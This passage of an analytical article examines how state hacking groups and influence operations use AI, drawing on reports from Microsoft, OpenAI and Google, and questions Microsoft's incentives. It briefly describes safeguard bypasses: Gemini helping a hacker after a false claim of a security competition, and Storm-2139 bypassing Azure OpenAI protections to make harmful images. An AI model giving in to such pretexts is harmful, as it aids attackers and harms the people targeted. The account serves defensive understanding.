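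Among the files, Genians found Korean-language tutorials on using language models in software, but no sign that Kimsuky had trained a model of its own. Its analysts concluded that the group was still researching how to build existing AI into its attacks. Two months later, Microsoft placed Emerald Sleet at "expanding", which is consistent with that conclusion. But the two findings do not fully confirm each other, because a group that moves its work onto private models will also look less advanced to a company that cannot see them.

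The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* presented the hackers' use of local models as a deliberate move away from commercial chatbots, which log activity and screen for abuse. It also noted that the evidence for the operation's scope came from one company's research. In the logs, however, a Kimsuky hacker wrote a question in Korean about Microsoft's Defender security software, translated it with Google Translate, and pasted the English version into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool. So providers could still see at least some of the group's work after it had set up local models.

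That visibility can be valuable. Google reported in 2025 that the Iranian group MuddyWater had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of one of the group's servers and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. A provider would not see the same mistake if the hacker used a private model.

Open-source tools create a related problem, because taking down the original does not remove the copies. The Chinese researcher behind ARTEX took the code off the software-sharing site GitHub in October 2026, but other developers had already copied it, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version. Under its 2024 principles, Microsoft can close a hacker's account or alert another provider, but neither step removes software that people already have.

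Even without chat logs, defenders can look for ARTEX's behaviour on the target's network. Microsoft recommended this because attackers can easily change details such as their internet address, and Greig quotes the company calling the behaviour the "most reliable and durable signal". Provider records were therefore a good source on what five groups asked ChatGPT in 2023, but they have become a weaker guide to how much state hackers use AI overall. Researchers now also need evidence from victims' networks and the hackers' own servers.

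### Does Microsoft's business shape the story?

Microsoft sells security products, and it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by the time the report came out. McGraw, who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft did not make its models more secure "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Bajak wrote that other security professionals had the same complaint. Critics could cite the Cyber Signals briefing that Microsoft published the same day as the findings, which recommended its own Security Copilot.

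Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits if customers think attackers are becoming more dangerous, but it also has a large stake in language models and benefits if people think the models give attackers little help. The 2024 publications could serve both interests, since the blog post was reassuring and Cyber Signals was more alarming. These incentives don't make either publication wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for figures.

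Microsoft said it published the report so that other defenders would know what well-known groups were attempting, even at an early stage, and how the companies were blocking them. This is sensible, because a security team can prepare for a technique before it becomes common, and other AI companies can look for the same groups among their own users. Microsoft was also restrained in describing the threat, telling TechTarget that attackers' ability to speed up and scale their work with AI was still "on the horizon".

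McGraw's remedy would not have stopped most of what the five groups did, because a model that refused such ordinary requests would be useless to everyone else. It applies better to later cases, such as when Coral Sleet got malicious code from a model. In another case, Gemini refused to help a Chinese-linked hacker, but then helped when the hacker claimed to be in a security competition. Google then strengthened the model's safeguards. Safer models would make such tricks harder, but they would do little about a group that runs an open model on its own machine.

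Microsoft's warnings have become more closely linked to its products since 2024. In its March 2026 report, Microsoft followed its findings with pages of advice on Defender, Purview, Security Copilot and other Microsoft services. Four days after the ARTEX report, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented one of the company's newer products as a way to turn a single article about a threat into checks, detections and a list of fixes. Other security companies do the same. Genians, for example, ended its Kimsuky report by describing how its own software would detect the attack.

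Outside evidence is the best safeguard against this conflict of interest, and it exists for several of the later claims. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team reported the APT28 malware under a different name, LAMEHUG, and the FBI published its own warning on ARTEX. Neither body sells security software, and their reports support the claim that hackers were using these tools. Readers still depend largely on Microsoft for its more detailed judgements, such as where each North Korean group belongs on the adoption scale. The account records behind the 2024 report also remain private.

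Critics could also ask whether Microsoft is as open about misuse of its own AI services as it was about accounts at OpenAI. It has made at least one such case public. In December 2024 its Digital Crimes Unit sued members of a network it later called Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that they had used customers' stolen login details to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

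The lawsuit counts in Microsoft's favour because it drew attention to a weakness in a service the company sold. But Storm-2139 was a criminal network, and Microsoft needed the court's help to shut down its infrastructure, which would have been difficult without publicity. The case is therefore limited evidence of how open the company would be if it found a state hacking group using its own models.

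## Microsoft's reports on AI in foreign influence operations

In 2024 the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence operations, published a series of reports on how Russia, China and Iran were using AI in propaganda. These were separate from the February 2024 report, which covered five hacking groups.

MTAC works with different evidence from the analysts who track intrusions. An intrusion leaves traces in private logs, and analysts who find them know that somebody got in. Propaganda is public, but it is hard to work out who made it, whether they used AI, and whether it changed anybody's mind. Many faked videos reach almost nobody outside the network of fake accounts that posted them.

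### Where MTAC came from

Microsoft acquired much of this expertise by buying Miburo, a company that detected foreign influence campaigns in 16 languages. Microsoft (2022) announced the purchase on 14 June 2022 and completed it on 1 July. Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, is a former US Army infantry officer and FBI special agent, according to the Milken Institute's *Clint Watts*. Watts went on to lead Microsoft's team. It was called the Digital Threat Analysis Center for a time, but Microsoft was calling it MTAC in its blog posts by May 2023.

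Microsoft wanted the Miburo analysts to work closely with MSTIC because states sometimes combine hacking with propaganda. During the 2020 US election, for example, the Iranian group Cotton Sandstorm used details from a breached voter database to falsely suggest that someone had cast fraudulent ballots. In March 2026, Microsoft's website still described MTAC as an active team that built on MSTIC's technical findings.

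### Taiwan's election

MTAC was reporting on AI propaganda before the February 2024 report. Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023) described China-linked accounts posting images, most likely made with AI image generators, to stir up arguments among US voters. According to *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft's April 2024 report on East Asia, Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024 were the first time the company had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

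The most prolific group was Storm-1376, also called Spamouflage or Dragonbridge, which Microsoft links to the Chinese Communist Party. On election day it posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. Microsoft called the voice "likely AI-generated", reasoning that Gou had made no such statement. That shows the recordings were fake, but a human mimic could also have produced them. YouTube removed them before many people had heard them. A forged letter from Gou endorsing the same candidate had circulated days earlier.

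Storm-1376 used AI-generated news presenters, made with CapCut, a tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, in videos about Taiwanese officials. Some presenters read from a 300-page e-book of scandalous accusations against President Tsai Ing-wen, according to Rappler's *Chinese cyber threats target PH, ASEAN nations amid Western military exercises* (2024). One presenter appeared both in a Taiwan campaign and in videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. The group also promoted AI-made memes accusing William Lai, the governing party's candidate, of embezzlement. The memes used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, so they were poorly suited to Taiwanese voters.

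Microsoft gave no viewing figures for this material, but it judged the effect on audiences to be low and headed its account "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) likewise found "little evidence" that Chinese AI content in the United States and elsewhere had swayed opinion. Lai won the election, but he might have won by more without the campaign, so his win doesn't show that it had no effect.

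### The Olympics film and the success of simple fakes

In the summer of 2023, Telegram channels that usually carried pro-Kremlin material began promoting "Olympics Has Fallen", a feature-length film attacking the leaders of the International Olympic Committee. The narrator sounded like Tom Cruise. Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) attributed the film to Storm-1679, a Russia-affiliated group. It said analysis had confirmed that the voice was AI-generated, but did not describe the tests. The makers had copied Netflix's opening sequence and invented five-star reviews from well-known newspapers. Microsoft thought the film showed more skill than most influence campaigns.

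Again, Microsoft published no audience figure. Two months later it wrote that Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI "to little effect".

Much of the group's other work was simpler. The group tricked US celebrities into recording messages on Cameo, a site that sells personalised videos, and edited adverts for the film into the videos. It also made short clips that imitated news broadcasters. In one clip with the France 24 logo, it falsely claimed that people had returned 24 percent of Olympic tickets for fear of terrorism.

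A fake video threatening an attack on the Games, supposedly from a Turkish ultranationalist organisation, provoked the clearest reaction of the fakes. Many people believed it was real, and Israel's Olympic Committee responded to it. Pro-Russian bot accounts spread the video widely, but Microsoft could not attribute it to a particular group and did not say that AI had produced it.

MTAC had already noticed this pattern. In April 2024, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) reported that fake news stories carrying the logos of real media outlets drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic AI video Microsoft had assessed, but it did not publish the numbers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since the two kinds of fake may have come from groups with very different means of spreading them.

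Distribution could explain much of the gap. Storm-1516, which Microsoft considered the most effective Russian group targeting the US election as of June 2024, typically began with a video of a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist. Websites that looked independent then covered the story. After days or weeks, real Americans repeated it, probably without knowing where it came from. The method depends on hiding the source, and a staged video with actors can work as well as a synthetic one.

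Microsoft also reported that real footage with a little AI audio was more convincing than a wholly invented video, and that faked audio was more convincing than faked video. It said people were easier to deceive when they were frightened, when news was breaking, or when the person being imitated was unfamiliar, such as a local election worker. They were also easier to deceive in private, on a phone call or in a direct message, where nobody else could point out the fake.

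MTAC mostly studies public material, but it expects AI fakes to be most persuasive in settings that outsiders can't observe. Its low estimate of AI's effect is therefore more reliable for public posts than for private messages.

### Storm-2035 and OpenAI's account closures

Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, published on 9 August 2024, described four websites that posed as US news outlets. The sites belonged to an Iranian network, Storm-2035, and targeted readers on opposite political sides. Nio Thinker published sarcastic attacks on Donald Trump for liberal readers, while Savannah Time claimed to be a "trusted source for conservative news" in Savannah, Georgia. The wider campaign began in 2020 or earlier and had more than a dozen sites in four languages.

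MTAC found signs of AI in the source code of the web pages and in the articles. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to rephrase articles stolen from US publications and to write headlines and keywords that would rank higher in search results. MTAC had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media.

A week later OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts connected to the network, with help from Microsoft's findings. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators had used the accounts to write articles for five websites and short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some of the comments reworded other people's posts. The operators also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to make the social media accounts look genuine.

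Three companies contributed evidence in this case. Microsoft had found the websites, but ChatGPT records first connected them to the social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022.

Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. bne IntelliNews' *OpenAI claims it banned “Iranian influence operations” using its tech* described "a trickle of views" and writing that was immediately recognisable as AI-made. It also reported that Savannah Time seemed to have taken pictures from other news sites. The operators still presented their exposure as a success. One asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's report proved Iranian operations had more impact than Russian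 or Chinese ones.

The closures did not end the operation. In June 2025, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported banning accounts that were again producing batches of comments for X, this time under the names of supposed residents of the countries they targeted. Operators can return after a failure like this when new comments take so few resources to produce.

### The count of AI-made content

By late 2025 Microsoft was more worried. Its Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2025) said that AI use in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" over the previous six months. A chart showed the number of "assessed AI content samples" from state adversaries, by the date they appeared online, rising from early 2023 to July 2025.

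News organisations described the size of the rise differently. Klepper (2025), in the Associated Press story *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*, reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in California Insider's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, described the same total as more than four times the July 2024 figure. Both comparisons can be true, because a number that has quadrupled has also more than doubled, but the second suggests much faster growth.

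Microsoft did not explain beside the chart whether a sample was a single post, a video that many accounts shared, or a whole campaign. The chart is unlikely to count every post, because Storm-1376 published hundreds of Korean-language posts in one 2023 campaign alone, about Japan's release of treated nuclear wastewater.

The total could also rise because MTAC searched harder or got better at recognising AI. It could be too low, because analysts are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes. As ordinary people and companies began using AI for more of their writing and images, propagandists would probably have done the same even if it brought them no larger audience.

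Microsoft assessed impact separately, based on what was at stake, how far the content spread and how long it lasted. It plotted average impact and sophistication scores for China, Iran and Russia on scales from 0 to 10, but did not state in the accompanying text whether impact had risen along with volume.

The 2026 edition ends before the final months of the US midterm campaign. Its table of contents has a chapter on nation-state and geopolitical threats but no heading for influence operations. In the opening statement, Microsoft (2026) discusses state activity mainly as access to critical infrastructure, data theft and destructive attacks.

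### Does more propaganda mean more influence?

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that the company had stopped in the three months to the end of May. Microsoft also tracked two of them, Doppelganger (as Storm-1099) and Spamouflage (as Storm-1376).

| Operation | Origin | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments for Telegram; fixing code for a Telegram bot |
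| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines |
| Spamouflage | China | Posts in several languages; research on social media activity; fixing code |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles, headlines and website tags |
| Zero Zeno | Israel (a commercial company, STOIC) | Articles and comments for several platforms |

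OpenAI found that AI let all five operations produce more text with fewer language errors than their staff could have alone. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular, and some operators carelessly published the models' refusal messages as posts. None of the operations attracted a substantial real audience. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which measures how far an operation spreads from 1 to 6. None scored above 2, the rating for operations that are active on several platforms but have not spread into genuine communities. Storm-2035 later scored at the low end of the same category.

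OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that the company disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks between the start of 2024 and October. Like Microsoft's count, that total measures activity. The individual cases provide the best evidence about audiences.

Those who stress volume can answer that a campaign can succeed even if no single post does. Microsoft described "AI-first actors" that had moved "from spectacle to saturation", flooding the internet with synthetic material to wear down audiences and the people who check for fakes. It also reported attempts to plant propaganda in the data used to train AI models. If that worked, people would see the propaganda in chatbots' answers, even if the original web page got no likes. Microsoft identified these as trends but offered no measurement showing that either tactic had worked.

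Some harm doesn't require a large audience. In 2023, a campaign aimed at Canadian members of parliament included AI-enhanced videos that falsely showed a Chinese dissident living in Canada making inflammatory remarks about the government. Such videos can intimidate the dissident or damage their standing with a few politicians.

The evidence from 2024 favours those who doubt that AI content had much influence on public opinion. Microsoft and OpenAI reached similar conclusions from different records, though Microsoft also warned that AI content might become more effective later. The 2025 count is good evidence that states were producing more AI content, but weak evidence that more people believed it.

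Neither company measured opinion directly. Likes and shares show whether people reacted to a post, but a widely shared post may still reach mostly people who already agree with it. To find out whether propaganda changes minds, researchers would need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, ideally by assigning them at random. The reports from 2024 and 2025 contain no such comparison. Nobody detected a change in opinion, but these methods could miss effects that are small or private.
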